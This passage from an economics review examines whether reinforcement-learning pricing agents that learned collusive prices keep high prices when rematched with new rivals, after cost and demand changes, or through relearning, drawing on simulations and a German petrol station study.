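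Suppose two agents have settled at a price of 1.775 and each earns 0.322 per round. One agent's table happens to make it charge 1.85 whenever it charged 1.85 and its rival charged 1.70 in the previous round. If the rival can bring about that pair of prices once, it can charge 1.70 forever and earn 0.378 per round, about 17.5% more than before. If getting there costs 0.173, the average net loss from a one-period price cut, the extra profit would cover that cost within four rounds.

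A trained agent doesn't find openings like this, because both agents have almost stopped exploring by the time its partner's policy has settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices survive because neither agent tries profitable deviations.

The 2020 experiment's results were more favorable. In about half of the pairs, both agents played best responses along their settled path, and the average loss from imperfect play there was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two sets of results are compatible. They read the earlier calculation as looking for improvements one step at a time, starting from the settled prices, which would miss a plan that loses money at first and makes it back later.

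Their explanation depends on that reading being right. The amount of training also matters. The gain was smaller in the pairs trained to the original stopping rule, and five pairs are too few to say precisely how much of the gain would remain.

### Genuine or spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), who ran the 2020 experiment, defend the view in *Algorithmic collusion* that these agents really do collude. They call collusion genuine when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious when agents charge high prices only because they have missed a chance to earn more by undercutting.

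To tell the two apart, they checked whether high prices appear only where punishment could work. They used a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Agents without memory can't punish, and after exploring at random they almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. Agents that remembered the last round also priced competitively if they put little weight on future profit. When they put a lot of weight on it, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit, and forced price cuts led to punishment.

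Other agents started with very high profit estimates for every price instead of exploring at random. Each price an agent tried earned less than estimated, so the agent moved on to another. These agents ended up charging high prices even when they had no memory or ignored future profits, and they did not punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues classify these high prices as spurious.

This is good evidence that memory and patience help to produce high prices, an effect that would be hard to explain if the agents had merely failed to learn. It doesn't show that the agents deter every profitable deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that deterrence is genuine against a one-period price cut, but call it spurious against the best available plan for deviating.

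Den Boer and colleagues question the forced-cut evidence. They constructed two policies that are not best replies to each other, yet a price cut still provokes a low price, prices then recover, and the cut loses money. Pair B behaves similarly. If the always-H agent has to charge L once, the copier charges L in the next round and prices then return to H, H. The agent that cut its price earns 4 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, so the copier seems to have punished it. But copying is not a best reply, because the copier could charge L every round and earn 4 each time without its partner ever reacting.

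The single basin is also weak evidence against the punishment reading, because Pair A has a single basin and its agents do punish. A matcher that undercuts gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so undercutting is unprofitable as long as the agent values next round's profit at more than half of this round's. Punishment can also occur with a very small basin, as under grim trigger, where the high price never returns after a disturbance.

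Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer some support for the punishment reading. They examined all 101 equilibria of a three-price version of the test market. In the typical collusive equilibria, almost every disturbance leads both firms to charge the low price for a round before they return to the high price. They looked for similar bottlenecks in 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with fifteen prices, trained with varying degrees of patience. Pairs with higher profits tended to have stronger bottlenecks, fewer direct routes to their settled prices and longer routes back. The correlations with the profit index were between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. Trained policies therefore have some of the structure of a punishment scheme, even if a clever opponent could get around it.

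The price wars that Epivent and Lambin observed after forced price rises don't settle whether the agents were genuinely colluding either. Calvano and colleagues still count such behavior as genuine collusion, though they find it puzzling that agents would learn it by trial and error.

### High prices without punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe how high prices can arise between agents that can't punish. They studied simple learners without memory, mainly in a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-price example.

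Suppose, with the profits from that example, that both agents have been charging H, so each estimates that H earns about 3. Eventually one tries L, earns 4 and switches to it. Its rival soon does the same. Both now earn 1, and since they charge L in almost every round, their estimates for L fall quickly. They rarely try H, so their estimates for H stay near 3. Before long both estimate that H earns more than L, and they go back to charging H.

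The agents experiment independently, but their mistaken estimates rise and fall together because each agent's profit depends on the other's action. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The coupling keeps prices high most of the time, with occasional spells of low prices. It disappears when an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, because the estimate for H no longer lags behind.

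Coupling depends on two agents learning at the same time, so there is no reason to expect an agent from another run to be coordinated with its new rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that a similar process may shape the tables in the test market, but this is still a conjecture. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners have no memory, and Calvano and colleagues found that memoryless agents learn to compete with enough random exploration.

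The dispute over whether the collusion is genuine matters less than one might expect to whether high prices survive a new rival. The matchers in pair A collude genuinely by Calvano and colleagues' definition, yet a matcher still cannot sustain high prices with a copier. Repeated-game theory allows many different rules to support the same high price, and two agents that each punish price cuts effectively against their original rivals may never return to a high price when paired with each other. Genuine collusion can therefore collapse after rematching.

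### Overfitting to a partner

Computer scientists had already found this problem in other games. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed that agents that learn together can overfit to one another and then do worse with agents from other training runs. They called this effect joint policy correlation.

Overfitting normally means that a model has learned accidental features of its training data and so performs badly on new data. Most of a pricing agent's data comes from its partner's behavior, so Eschenbaum and colleagues apply the term to pricing agents too, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree.

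More training rounds with the same partner are unlikely to help agents collude with a new rival much, although more data of the same kind often reduces ordinary overfitting. Extra rounds mostly repeat the situations that the partner already produces. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained agents until their policies stopped changing, and the agents still couldn't collude with agents they hadn't trained with. Reducing what the agents can observe is more promising, since it leaves fewer situations in which their policies can differ.

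Firms that wanted high prices from frozen Q-learning agents of the standard kind would therefore have to coordinate on more than the choice of software. The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that, even for agents that learn in the market, the synchronization in the standard experiments suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. In those experiments, both competitors start at the same moment and use the same algorithm, settings and list of possible prices. The rematching results imply that standard frozen agents need still closer coordination, because agents that share all those settings fail to collude if they trained in separate runs. The firms would have to train their agents together or settle on a different design, such as one in which each agent sees only its own last price. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that separately trained agents of this kind can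 keep prices high in some markets.

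## What happens when costs, demand or the number of sellers change?

Whether collusive pricing survives these changes depends mainly on whether the agents trained with them. Agents that face random demand, unequal costs or an intermittent seller throughout training still learn to charge high prices, and most published robustness results come from this kind of test. Agents that meet new conditions only after training have done much worse, though researchers have tried very few such changes.

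### A rival with unfamiliar costs

Eschenbaum and colleagues tested differences in cost by pairing each frozen agent with a rival that had trained with a different cost. Each agent kept its own cost, which was between 1.0 and 1.7. The profit index had averaged about 0.80 in training. Over the first 1,000 rounds with the new rivals, it averaged about 0.22, 72% lower.

Because the researchers raised quality along with cost, this drop can't come from a change in what the firms could earn. Every firm has $a_i-c_i=1$, and customers in the demand formula respond to quality minus price, which becomes

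$$a_i-p_{i,t}=1-(p_{i,t}-c_i)$$

Sales now depend only on the two firms' markups. The Nash markup is 0.473 and the monopoly markup is 0.925 whatever the costs, so the attainable profits never change. To earn the same markup, a firm with a cost of 1.7 has to charge 0.70 more than a firm with a cost of 1.0.

A frozen agent, however, observes only its rival's prices, not their markups. Suppose an agent with a cost of 1.0 meets a rival with a cost of 1.7 that charges 2.40, a moderately high price for that rival. In the agent's training, 2.40 was far above the monopoly price, and when its partner charged that much, it was almost always experimenting. The agent's response therefore comes from table entries that it learned early and rarely corrected.

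The agents came closest to the Nash profit when their costs were nearly equal, although this would suggest that the largest cost gaps do the most damage. That is probably because the index averages the two firms' profits, and one firm can do well on its own when the gap is large. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that the higher scores came from the firm with the lower cost.

For example, suppose the firm with a cost of 1.0 charges 1.50 and the firm with a cost of 1.7 charges 2.40. Under the demand formula, their profits are 0.316 and 0.198. The index for the pair is 0.30, which looks like mild collusion, but the second firm earns less than the 0.223 it would earn if both charged their Nash prices.

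The price grid distorts the scores as well. Every agent chose from the same twenty prices, between about 1.36 and 2.74, so that one list would cover all the cost levels. Nearly all of these prices are above the Nash price for a firm with a cost of 1.0, and most are below it for a firm with a cost of 1.7. Two low-cost firms can therefore beat the Nash profit by pricing at random. The table puts Eschenbaum and colleagues' figures for random pricing on the profit index. (They print the original figures as percentages, but the demand formula shows that they are fractions, so that 0.13 means 13% of the Nash profit.)

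| Cost of both firms | Profit index after training | Profit index if both price at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 1.3 | 0.87 | −0.16 |
| 1.4 | 0.84 | −0.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.70 |
| 1.6 | 0.70 | −1.05 |
| 1.7 | 0.73 | −1.42 |

An index of 0.2 between two low-cost agents may therefore reflect only a favorable list of prices. The training results at high costs are more impressive than they look, because those agents had to find the few profitable prices.

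The bigger problem is that the rival changed along with its cost. Rematching agents without changing costs had already reduced profits to about the Nash level, so the new rival is enough to explain the whole collapse. The test provides no evidence that unfamiliar costs did further harm, but it can't rule that out, because the one-sided profits and the grid may mask it.

### Unequal costs from the start of training

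Unequal costs reduce collusive profits much less when the agents train with them. In their 2020 experiments, Calvano and colleagues lowered one firm's cost without changing product quality. The profit index was 85% with equal costs, 81% when the cheaper firm's cost was three quarters of its rival's, and 76% when it was half.

Calvano and colleagues think even this modest decline in the index comes from how the agents divided the gains, so it may not mean that coordination became harder. Maximizing joint profit would require the lower-cost firm to sell more than it does under competition and the higher-cost firm to sell less. The higher-cost firm could then earn less than its Nash profit, and the agents have no way to compensate each other. They instead settled on prices that gave the higher-cost firm a disproportionate share of the gains but somewhat reduced the total.

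Luo and colleagues used a different design and reached a different conclusion about unequal costs. They first trained each agent with a partner that had the same cost, then matched agents with costs of 1 and 0.8 and let them keep learning for 10,000 rounds. They also treated the choice of software as part of the competition. Each firm knew its rival's cost and picked one of ten combinations of starting policy and learning speed.

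Collusion did not persist when the firms' costs differed. The low-cost firm did best with policies that had colluded little in training, and it updated them slowly. The high-cost firm mostly chose policies that had earned well even against a rival whose strategy was computed to exploit them. With equal costs of 1, firms that chose policies this way reached profit indices of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

Unfamiliar costs seem to explain only a small part of that difference. Averaging Luo and colleagues' scores over all pairings of the ten strategies gives a profit index of about 0.28 with unequal costs, compared with 0.36 when both costs were 1 and 0.32 when both were 0.8. If strategies are picked at random, then, the agents colluded almost as well with unequal costs as with equal ones. The cost gap had more effect on which strategies a profit-seeking firm would pick, because the low-cost firm had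 more to gain from undercutting. Every agent here also faced a new rival, whether costs were equal or unequal, so this comparison is somewhat cleaner than the frozen test.

### Demand that rises and falls

Studies of changing demand have trained agents under the changes from the start. In the simplest case, Calvano and colleagues drew the appeal of the outside good at random each period from three equally likely levels, independently of earlier draws. The agents set their prices without knowing the current level. The profit index was 80% with small shocks and 70% with larger ones. The agents could still see each other's last price, so they could tell a rival's price cut from a fall in demand.

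Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues removed that safeguard in their follow-up, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020; journal version 2021). They studied firms that choose how much to produce, where the market price depends on total output and random demand. Each agent sees only the last market price, and a low one may mean either that demand was weak or that the rival produced more than usual.

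In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, demand was either about 3% above or 3% below its average, with equal probability. Agents that couldn't see each other's output still reached a profit index of 76%, compared with 90% when demand was constant. Random demand itself caused some of that loss. When the agents could see each other's output, the same shocks lowered the index from 84% to 80%, so Calvano and colleagues attribute about nine percentage points of the loss to not seeing the rival's output. With five demand levels, up to a sixth above or below the average, the index was 72%.

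The trained agents respond to a low price by producing more, which pushes the price down further and punishes a rival that has been overproducing. They respond more strongly the lower the last price was, so the price war dies out as the price recovers, even though neither agent stores when it began. Weak demand also lowers the price, so it sets off the same price war even when neither agent has cheated.

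These policies therefore survive a disturbance in the market without further learning. But demand was low in about half of all training periods, so the agents had already experienced this disturbance hundreds of thousands of times, always with the same partner.

In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) built a market in which two agents sell identical products at zero cost and the cheaper agent takes every customer. Demand is high or low with equal probability in each period, and both agents learn which before they set their prices. The monopoly price is 5 when demand is high and 3 when it is low.

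Undercutting is most tempting in a boom. If both firms charge 2.50, a firm that drops to 2.00 gains 3.6 in a slump and 6.6 in a boom. A later price war would cost it the same in either case, because today's demand doesn't help predict tomorrow's. The economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that a cartel of moderately patient firms should therefore lower its prices in booms, to make cheating less attractive.

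Ye trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents for each discount factor from 0.60 to 0.99. The results differed sharply between patient and less patient agents.

| | Discount factor 0.96 | Discount factor 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common pattern | Same constant price from both agents | Lower prices in booms |
| Share of runs with this pattern | 49% | 49% |
| Average price in slumps | 2.66 | 2.11 |
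| Average price in booms | 2.66 | 1.05 |
| Profit index | 0.81 | 0.40 |

The patient agents mostly ignored the state of demand. Their high prices were also fairly well protected, since undercutting by one step on the price grid was profitable in only 17% of tests that began in a slump and 31% of those that began in a boom. In theory, such patient firms would charge more in booms, and Ye suggests that the agents' memory prevented this. They remembered the last prices but not the state of demand at the time, so they could not tell a normal slump price from a price cut in a boom. When Ye let them remember the previous state of demand as well, 57% of runs ended with higher prices in booms.

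The less patient agents behaved roughly as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted, although the theory puts the switch to lower boom prices at a discount factor of 0.58, well below 0.76. Their pricing was much less secure, since a price cut was profitable about 55% of the time. The threat of punishment therefore can't be what kept prices up. Ye attributes the pattern's survival to the training process. Prices soon returned to their usual cycle after an agent experimented with another price, so the agents kept gathering most of their experience within that cycle.

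Ye also trained pairs in which only one agent could see the state of demand. Compared with pairs in which both could see it, profits were 4% lower among patient agents and 43% lower among less patient ones, whose profit index fell to about 0.23. According to Ye, the informed agent cuts its price in booms, and the uninformed agent treats this as cheating and retaliates. The resulting price wars lower prices in both booms and slumps until the informed agent stops varying its price.

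The less patient agents earned 7% more when neither could see demand than when both could. A mismatch, in which only one agent could see demand, reduced their profits even though the two had trained together from the beginning.

### More sellers, and sellers that come and go

Calvano and colleagues also trained their groups of three and four agents together from scratch. The groups of three reached a profit index of 64%, and the groups of four reached 56%. In early laboratory experiments with people, collusion declined more steeply as the number of sellers grew. Two sellers often colluded tacitly, three rarely did and four almost never did, though some later experiments have found more collusion in larger groups.

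Some of the decline among the agents comes from too little training. Each agent's table grows from 3,375 cells with two firms to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. The agents explored on the same schedule in every case, so they visited each cell far less often in the larger groups. When the researchers had the three-firm groups explore more and learn at a lower rate, the index rose to about 75%. Punishments in the larger groups looked much like those between two firms but tended to be harsher and longer.

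The experiment closest to real entry adds an outsider that joins and leaves the market at random. In one version it turns a monopoly into a duopoly, and in another it joins two established firms. Each period it has a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of switching, so it stays for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The profit index fell below 60%, and the agents played best replies to one another along the path they settled into in fewer than 10% of runs, compared with about half in the baseline market. Punishments were also mild, so price cuts were often profitable. Calvano and colleagues attribute these results to the larger table and the added uncertainty.

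Collusion suffered even though the agents routinely encountered entry during training. Over a million training periods, the outsider would arrive about 500 times at the higher rate and about 50 times at the lower one. Each agent's table had separate rows for periods without the outsider, so the agents could always detect whether it was present and learn separate prices for each case. The outsider was also a learning agent and trained alongside the others. If a new firm entered a market of two settled agents for the first time, neither the firm nor the agents would have any of these advantages.

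### Entrants and demand shifts the agents never met

A non-exhaustive search of recent preprints found no study that introduces an entrant or an unannounced shift in demand into a market where trained reinforcement learners already collude. Frick, who trained neural-network agents, leaves entry and exit to future research. Even then, he suggests training agents from scratch in markets with entry and exit and comparing the results with real prices.

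One reason for the gap may be that such tests reveal little about the standard frozen agents, which respond only to past prices. Suppose two frozen agents charge 1.775 in the standard test market, a price index of 0.67, and product quality then rises from 2 to 2.3 for both firms. The demand formula now gives a higher Nash price of 1.491 and a higher monopoly price of 2.152. The agents keep charging 1.775, so their price index drops to 0.43. If quality instead falls to 1.7, the monopoly price drops to 1.717 and the agents' index rises to 1.21. An informative test would need agents that observe something about demand, such as their own sales, or agents that keep learning.

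A new seller causes a similar problem. If the two frozen agents keep charging 1.775 because each observes only the other's price, an entrant with the same cost and quality earns the most by charging about 1.53. The entrant then earns 0.278 per period, while each established firm's profit falls from 0.322 to 0.152. The profit index for the three firms together is 57%, not far below the 64% that three agents reached by training together, but here the entrant is undercutting two firms that don't observe its price. A study of entry would have to report what each firm earns and whether the established firms respond, because the average alone could be mistaken for successful collusion.

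Some market changes affect only one firm. A supplier may raise its price to a single seller, for example, and the higher cost may last for months. Calvano and colleagues did not study lasting shocks of this kind, but they expect them to make collusion harder to sustain. A rival sees the price change but not its cause, so it has to guess whether the change reflects new circumstances or an attempt to steal customers. Ye's pairs with one informed agent come closest to this problem. Only the more patient agents coped, and all of the agents had more than a million periods to adjust to a better-informed partner.

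## Do high prices return if the agents keep learning?

High prices do return in simulations. Two research teams paired trained Q-learning agents with new rivals and let them keep learning, and in both experiments profits climbed most of the way back to their old level. It is less clear whether the earlier training helped, or whether a firm in a real market could wait long enough for profits to recover.

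### Rematching with learning switched on

Calvano and colleagues took agents that had finished training, gave them new rivals and let them keep learning. They switched off random exploration, so each agent always charged the price with the highest entry in its table. The average profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose quickly and settled somewhat below its original level. The agents finished learning in less than a tenth of the original training time, and the published plot of the recovery covers 40,000 periods. With exploration turned back on, the profit index returned to its original level.

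Agents that never experiment can still change their prices, because profits below what they expect reduce the value they assign to the current price. Suppose a new pair keeps repeating a round in which one agent earns the Nash profit of 0.223. Its table still values its current price at 6.44, which it learned when it earned 0.322 a round. Each repetition lowers that entry by about 0.014. If the next-best price in the same row is valued at 6.20, the agent switches to it after about 17 rounds. The pair is then in a new situation, where the same thing can happen again. The switching stops when the pair reaches a round, or a cycle of rounds, that is profitable enough for the highest entries to stay highest.

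Eschenbaum and colleagues also let their rematched agents update their policies without exploring. The agents already earned more than the Nash profit on average over the first 1,000 rounds, and once their policies had stabilized, they were colluding at a fairly high level again.

High profits also returned between firms with different costs. Frozen agents had averaged about 0.22 on the profit index against such rivals. For agents that kept learning, the published results average about 0.78, close to the 0.80 they had reached in training. The lowest average for either firm, at any combination of costs, was 0.65.

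Relearning also changed how the firms split the gains. In the frozen test, the low-cost firm took most of them. After relearning with the widest cost gap, the high-cost firm had a profit index of about 0.87 and the low-cost firm about 0.76. When firms with unequal costs train together from the start, the split also tends to favor the high-cost firm, so the rematched pairs seem to have found new prices that suited their costs instead of returning to the old ones.

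Further learning did not help every type of agent. In some markets, agents that see only their own last price can keep prices high with new rivals even when their policies are frozen. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let these agents keep learning after a rematch, the agents did worse than with frozen policies.

In a shorter workshop version of the study, Eschenbaum and colleagues report that updating restores collusion "only in the current environment", with or without exploration, even when agents learn in one environment after another. An agent that moved on to a third rival would presumably have to learn to collude again. This fits with how the tables work, since updating overwrites only the entries for situations that the current pair visits. It also fits with Arslan and colleagues' finding that agents with one lasting partner learn to charge more than agents that switch partners.

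### Does the earlier training help?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso write that the old policies contribute nothing to relearning. Their experiments can't establish this because they tested only frozen policies. A table that produces poor prices when frozen could still be a good starting point for learning.

The agents relearned faster than they first learned, but this does not by itself show that anything carried over from their old tables. Much of the original training time passed while random exploration died down, and the rematched agents skipped this phase. They could therefore have relearned faster even if the old tables were useless.

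A fairer comparison would use untrained agents that also don't explore. Calvano and colleagues tested something close to this as a robustness check. They switched exploration off and started new agents with very high profit estimates for every price, which pushes an agent to try one price after another. These agents learned to collude almost perfectly, so high prices can emerge without earlier training or random exploration. But the paper doesn't report how long these agents took to learn, so we can't tell whether agents with trained tables were any quicker.

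The recovery after a rematch may work the same way. An agent that colluded in training values its settled price at about 6.44, whereas earning the Nash profit forever is worth only 4.46. Against an unfamiliar rival, its table is too optimistic, much like the tables of those untrained agents. If this optimism drives the recovery, the old training contributes high estimates that stop the agent from settling for competitive profits, but no knowledge of how to coordinate.

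This explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by shuffling the entries within each row of the trained tables before rematching the agents. Shuffling would preserve the high estimates but destroy the pricing rule. If the agents returned to high prices just as fast, the old rule would have contributed nothing to the recovery.

The similarity also raises doubt about whether the relearned prices reflect real collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues later classed the high prices of such untrained, optimistic agents as spurious collusion. Rematched agents that relearn without exploring could have the same weakness, because once they settle they never find out what undercutting would earn. The obvious first check would be to force a price cut and see how relearned pairs respond, but neither rematching paper describes such a test.

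If exploration restarts on its original schedule, it overwrites nearly all of what the old tables held, which is close to training from scratch. The full recovery with exploration turned back on therefore doesn't show that the old tables helped.

The experiments show that learning can restore high prices with a new partner even when the old policy is nearly useless against that partner. The evidence does not establish that nothing carries over.

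### How long would relearning take?

Researchers count learning time in rounds, and how long a round lasts depends on how often firms change their prices. The table converts four counts from the simulations into calendar time, assuming firms reprice 24 hours a day.

| Learning process | Rounds | Repricing every minute | Every ten minutes | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners recovering after a rematch | 40,000 | 28 days | 9 months | 4.6 years |
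| A newer algorithm learning from scratch | 50,000 | 35 days | 11 months | 5.7 years |
| Q-learners training from scratch, mid-range settings | 850,000 | 1.6 years | 16 years | 97 years |
| Q-learners training from scratch, twenty prices | 2,000,000 | 3.8 years | 38 years | 228 years |

The first and third counts come from Calvano and colleagues, the second from Frick, and the last, a rounded figure, from Eschenbaum and colleagues. The table helps explain why the two rematching papers describe relearning so differently. Calvano and colleagues call the recovery quite rapid, and it is rapid compared with the original training. Eschenbaum and colleagues consider relearning in the market probably infeasible, which is reasonable if prices change once an hour.

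A firm can't speed up learning simply by changing its prices more often. As Frick points out, each round must last long enough for customers to respond to the new price and for the firm to see the resulting profit. A shop that sells three units a day learns almost nothing from a price that lasts one minute. In financial markets, by contrast, Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions could take place within days or even hours, though they add that their model doesn't describe such markets as it stands.

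Short rounds also make the simulated agents implausibly impatient. With a discount factor of 0.95 and one round an hour, profit a day from now counts for only 29% as much as profit now. A real firm is far more patient, so its agent would need a discount factor very close to 1. Q-learning works badly at such high discount factors, and Calvano and colleagues found that the profit index eventually falls as the discount factor approaches 1.

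The profit lost during relearning might be less of an obstacle than the time it takes. At an index of 20%, a firm earns about 0.246 a round, which is 23% less than it earned with its old partner but 10% more than the Nash profit. A firm that expected ordinary competition would therefore have no strong reason to switch the software off. These figures are averages, though, and one firm in a pair could do badly while the other does well. A rival might also be able to take advantage of an agent that is still learning, a question that Calvano and colleagues leave open.

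### Faster algorithms

If an algorithm could learn to collude quickly from scratch, it would hardly matter whether its old policy worked against a new rival. Frick tested how fast that learning could be by training pairs of agents with soft actor-critic, which uses one neural network to estimate the long-run profit from each price and another to choose prices. The agent learns about many prices at once, and it learns where to explore instead of following a fixed schedule.

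Some of the agents reached collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods, about a twentieth of the time that Q-learning needs, but their results were much weaker. Across 100 runs, the profit index averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%. By Frick's own benchmark, firms that price at random would score about 40%. Profits alone are therefore poor evidence that most of these pairs learned to collude, and the case for collusion depends on how they respond to price cuts.

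A one-period price cut brought no extra profit in 41% of tests after 10,000 periods of training, 29% after 30,000 and 36% after 50,000. At 10,000 periods, prices were still close to Nash, where a firm gains almost nothing from a cut, so a cut could bring no extra profit even if no one punished it. The later rise from 29% to 36% could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap.

Where price cuts did raise profit, Frick reports typical gains of only hundredths of a percent. That figure understates the incentive to cut prices, because it averages the gain over 100 periods. A cut that raised profit by 3% in one period and changed nothing afterwards would appear as a gain of 0.03%.

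Frick mentions that agents trained with proximal policy optimization, which is also used to fine-tune language models, were faster still, passing a profit index of 80% in about 5,000 periods. With hourly pricing, that would take about seven months. These agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a competitor could have undercut them without triggering a price cut. Two such agents from separate training runs would probably keep prices high from the start, because neither reacts to the other.

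Faster learning can also remove high prices altogether. In work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that Frick discusses, agents used some economic knowledge to estimate what every available price would have earned, and updated all their estimates in each round. They learned far faster than ordinary Q-learners, but their prices typically ended up at the Nash level.

None of this directly tests relearning. Frick trained his agents from scratch alongside other untrained agents, and he leaves it to future research to match trained agents with new rivals or retrain them. His agents took about as long to learn with three firms as with two, but with four they needed around 100,000 periods before price cuts became unprofitable in a sizable share of tests. That many periods would take more than eleven years at one price change an hour.

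### What happened at German petrol stations

The main field evidence on learning over time is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software.

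The researchers could not see which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) tracked how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. Most of the shifts came in mid-2017. Stations that choose to buy the software may differ from others in ways that affect their margins, so the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

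In markets with two stations, margins rose by about 38% when both adopted and did not change when only one did. Accounts of the research agree more on which stations gained than on how much. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team, puts the increase at almost 40% in markets with two or three stations. The announcement of a talk by Ershov at MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30%, and Bichler and colleagues cite 28%. The team also began using four signs instead of three to identify adopters, which reduced the estimated share of adopters from about 30% of stations to 20%.

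Margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the programs needed to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Consistent with this, once both stations in a market used the software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

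According to Frick, prices in this market change about once an hour. That is roughly 8,800 rounds a year, less than a fifth of what his agents needed and under 1% of a million. The software is therefore very unlikely to have learned as a simulated Q-learner does, from scratch and by trial and error against one local rival. Clark and Ershov report that developers say their programs train on historical data first and then keep learning from live results. This would give the programs a head start, but it would also make what they learned before entering the market hard to separate from what they learned afterwards.

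### Why prices alone can't separate transfer from relearning

A program whose policy nearly works against a new rival and needs only small corrections could leave the same price record as one that starts with nothing useful and learns quickly. In both cases, margins could stay flat for a year and then rise, after which the program would respond promptly to price cuts. Prices show only what a program charged in the situations that came up. To find out what policy it started with, an investigator would need to know what it would have charged in other situations on the day it was installed.

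If the programs had arrived with policies that already worked together, margins should have risen at once, not a year later. But learning by the programs isn't the only possible explanation for the delay. Suppliers might have improved their software during the year, or station owners might have changed its settings, although one supplier said that 80% to 90% of owners leave the defaults alone. The adoption dates are also estimates.

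Assad and colleagues found that suppliers disclose few details about the programs themselves. In the one published description they could examine, the program seemed closer to learning passively from past data than to experimenting actively, as Q-learning does. The description came from a2i Systems, a Danish company. A German trade magazine had described the company's software as available in Germany, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active there.

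The German study also doesn't show what happens when one of two programs that already keep prices high together is replaced, because its stations moved from human pricing to software. A market in which one of two automated stations switched software supplier would be a much closer test. Even there, a quick recovery in prices could mean either that the new program's policy already suited its rival or that one of the programs had adapted.

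Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the industry. If the authorities had copies saved on the day of installation and a year later, they could stop both from learning further and run them against the same rivals. If only the later copy kept prices high, the program must have learned to do so in the market.

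## Can training or design make high prices hold against strangers?

Leaving the rival's price out of an agent's table is one design change that can make high prices hold against strangers. The agent then sets about the same price against a stranger as it did against its training partner, but it can't respond to a rival that undercuts it. In the pricing experiment that comes closest to testing it, training agents with several partners lowered prices and gave little protection against strangers.

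### Agents that see only their own last price

Eschenbaum and colleagues retrained their agents to see only their own price from the last round, not their rival's, which cut each agent's table from 400 rows to 20. They then froze the policies and rematched agents from separate runs. At every cost level, the profit index was almost the same as in training, and it stayed there when the pairs played on until their prices settled. Even in training, though, the index was high only in some markets, mainly those with higher costs, and the researchers don't explain why.

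A frozen agent of this kind chooses its next price from a fixed list, based only on its own last price. Suppose the list gives 1.50 after 1.43, 1.78 after 1.50 and 1.78 after 1.78. An agent that starts at 1.43 reaches 1.78 in two rounds and stays there, whichever rival it faces and whatever that rival does.

So part of the result follows directly from the design, but it could still have failed in two ways. An agent's list might have led to a high price from some starting prices and a low price from others. Eschenbaum and colleagues checked for this by restarting trained pairs from random prices, and the pairs generally returned to a single outcome. Profits might also have fallen even if each agent kept charging the same prices, because a firm's profit also depends on its rival's price, but on average they hardly fell.

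An agent that can't see its rival's price can't punish a price cut. If the agent always charges 1.775 in the standard test market, a rival can raise its own profit from 0.322 to 0.353 a round by charging about 1.60, and can do so every round because the agent never responds. The agent's profit then drops to 0.227, barely above the Nash level.

So these agents don't collude in the narrow sense of the word. They keep charging a high price when they face a new rival, much like Tran and Yu's language-model agents, which had learned to ignore their rivals. Customers still pay more, and two firms using such agents could keep prices high as long as neither tried undercutting the other.

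In Eschenbaum and colleagues' tests, further learning after agents were paired with new rivals weakened their habit of charging high prices. A likely reason is that a new rival sometimes charges less than the old one did. The agent then earns less than its table predicts and moves away from a price it would otherwise have kept.

### Keeping or reshuffling partners

Arslan and colleagues varied which partners the agents trained with. They preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses, the tests and the number of runs before collecting data. They wanted to know whether keeping one partner raises prices. But in half of the runs the agents switched partners throughout training, so the experiment also gives some evidence on training with several partners.

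Four agents competed in sixteen two-seller markets at once for 8,000 rounds. In half of the 40 runs, each agent kept the same partner. In the other half, the agents were re-paired at random about every 50 rounds. The runs also differed in whether agents could see the rival's last price and whether they could exchange short messages, which made eight conditions with five runs each. Each agent included a small language model, but a Q-learning table determined its preferred price. The messages made no difference, and in one check the agents sent the same sentence whatever the market conditions.

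In the main registered result, keeping one partner raised the profit index by 0.27 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the difference was positive in all twenty matched pairs of runs. Part of the gap arose because reshuffled agents did badly. All agents began with a policy that scored 0.39, but where rivals' prices were hidden, reshuffled agents averaged 0.23 over training, while agents with one partner averaged 0.53.

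The runs with hidden prices are the most relevant to the dispute about punishment, because agents in them could not react to a price cut. Keeping one partner still raised profits in these runs, and the profit gap was largest at the end of training. When agents could see their rivals' prices, the final gap was smaller and may have been zero. These comparisons were not in the registered plan, so they are less reliable than the main result.

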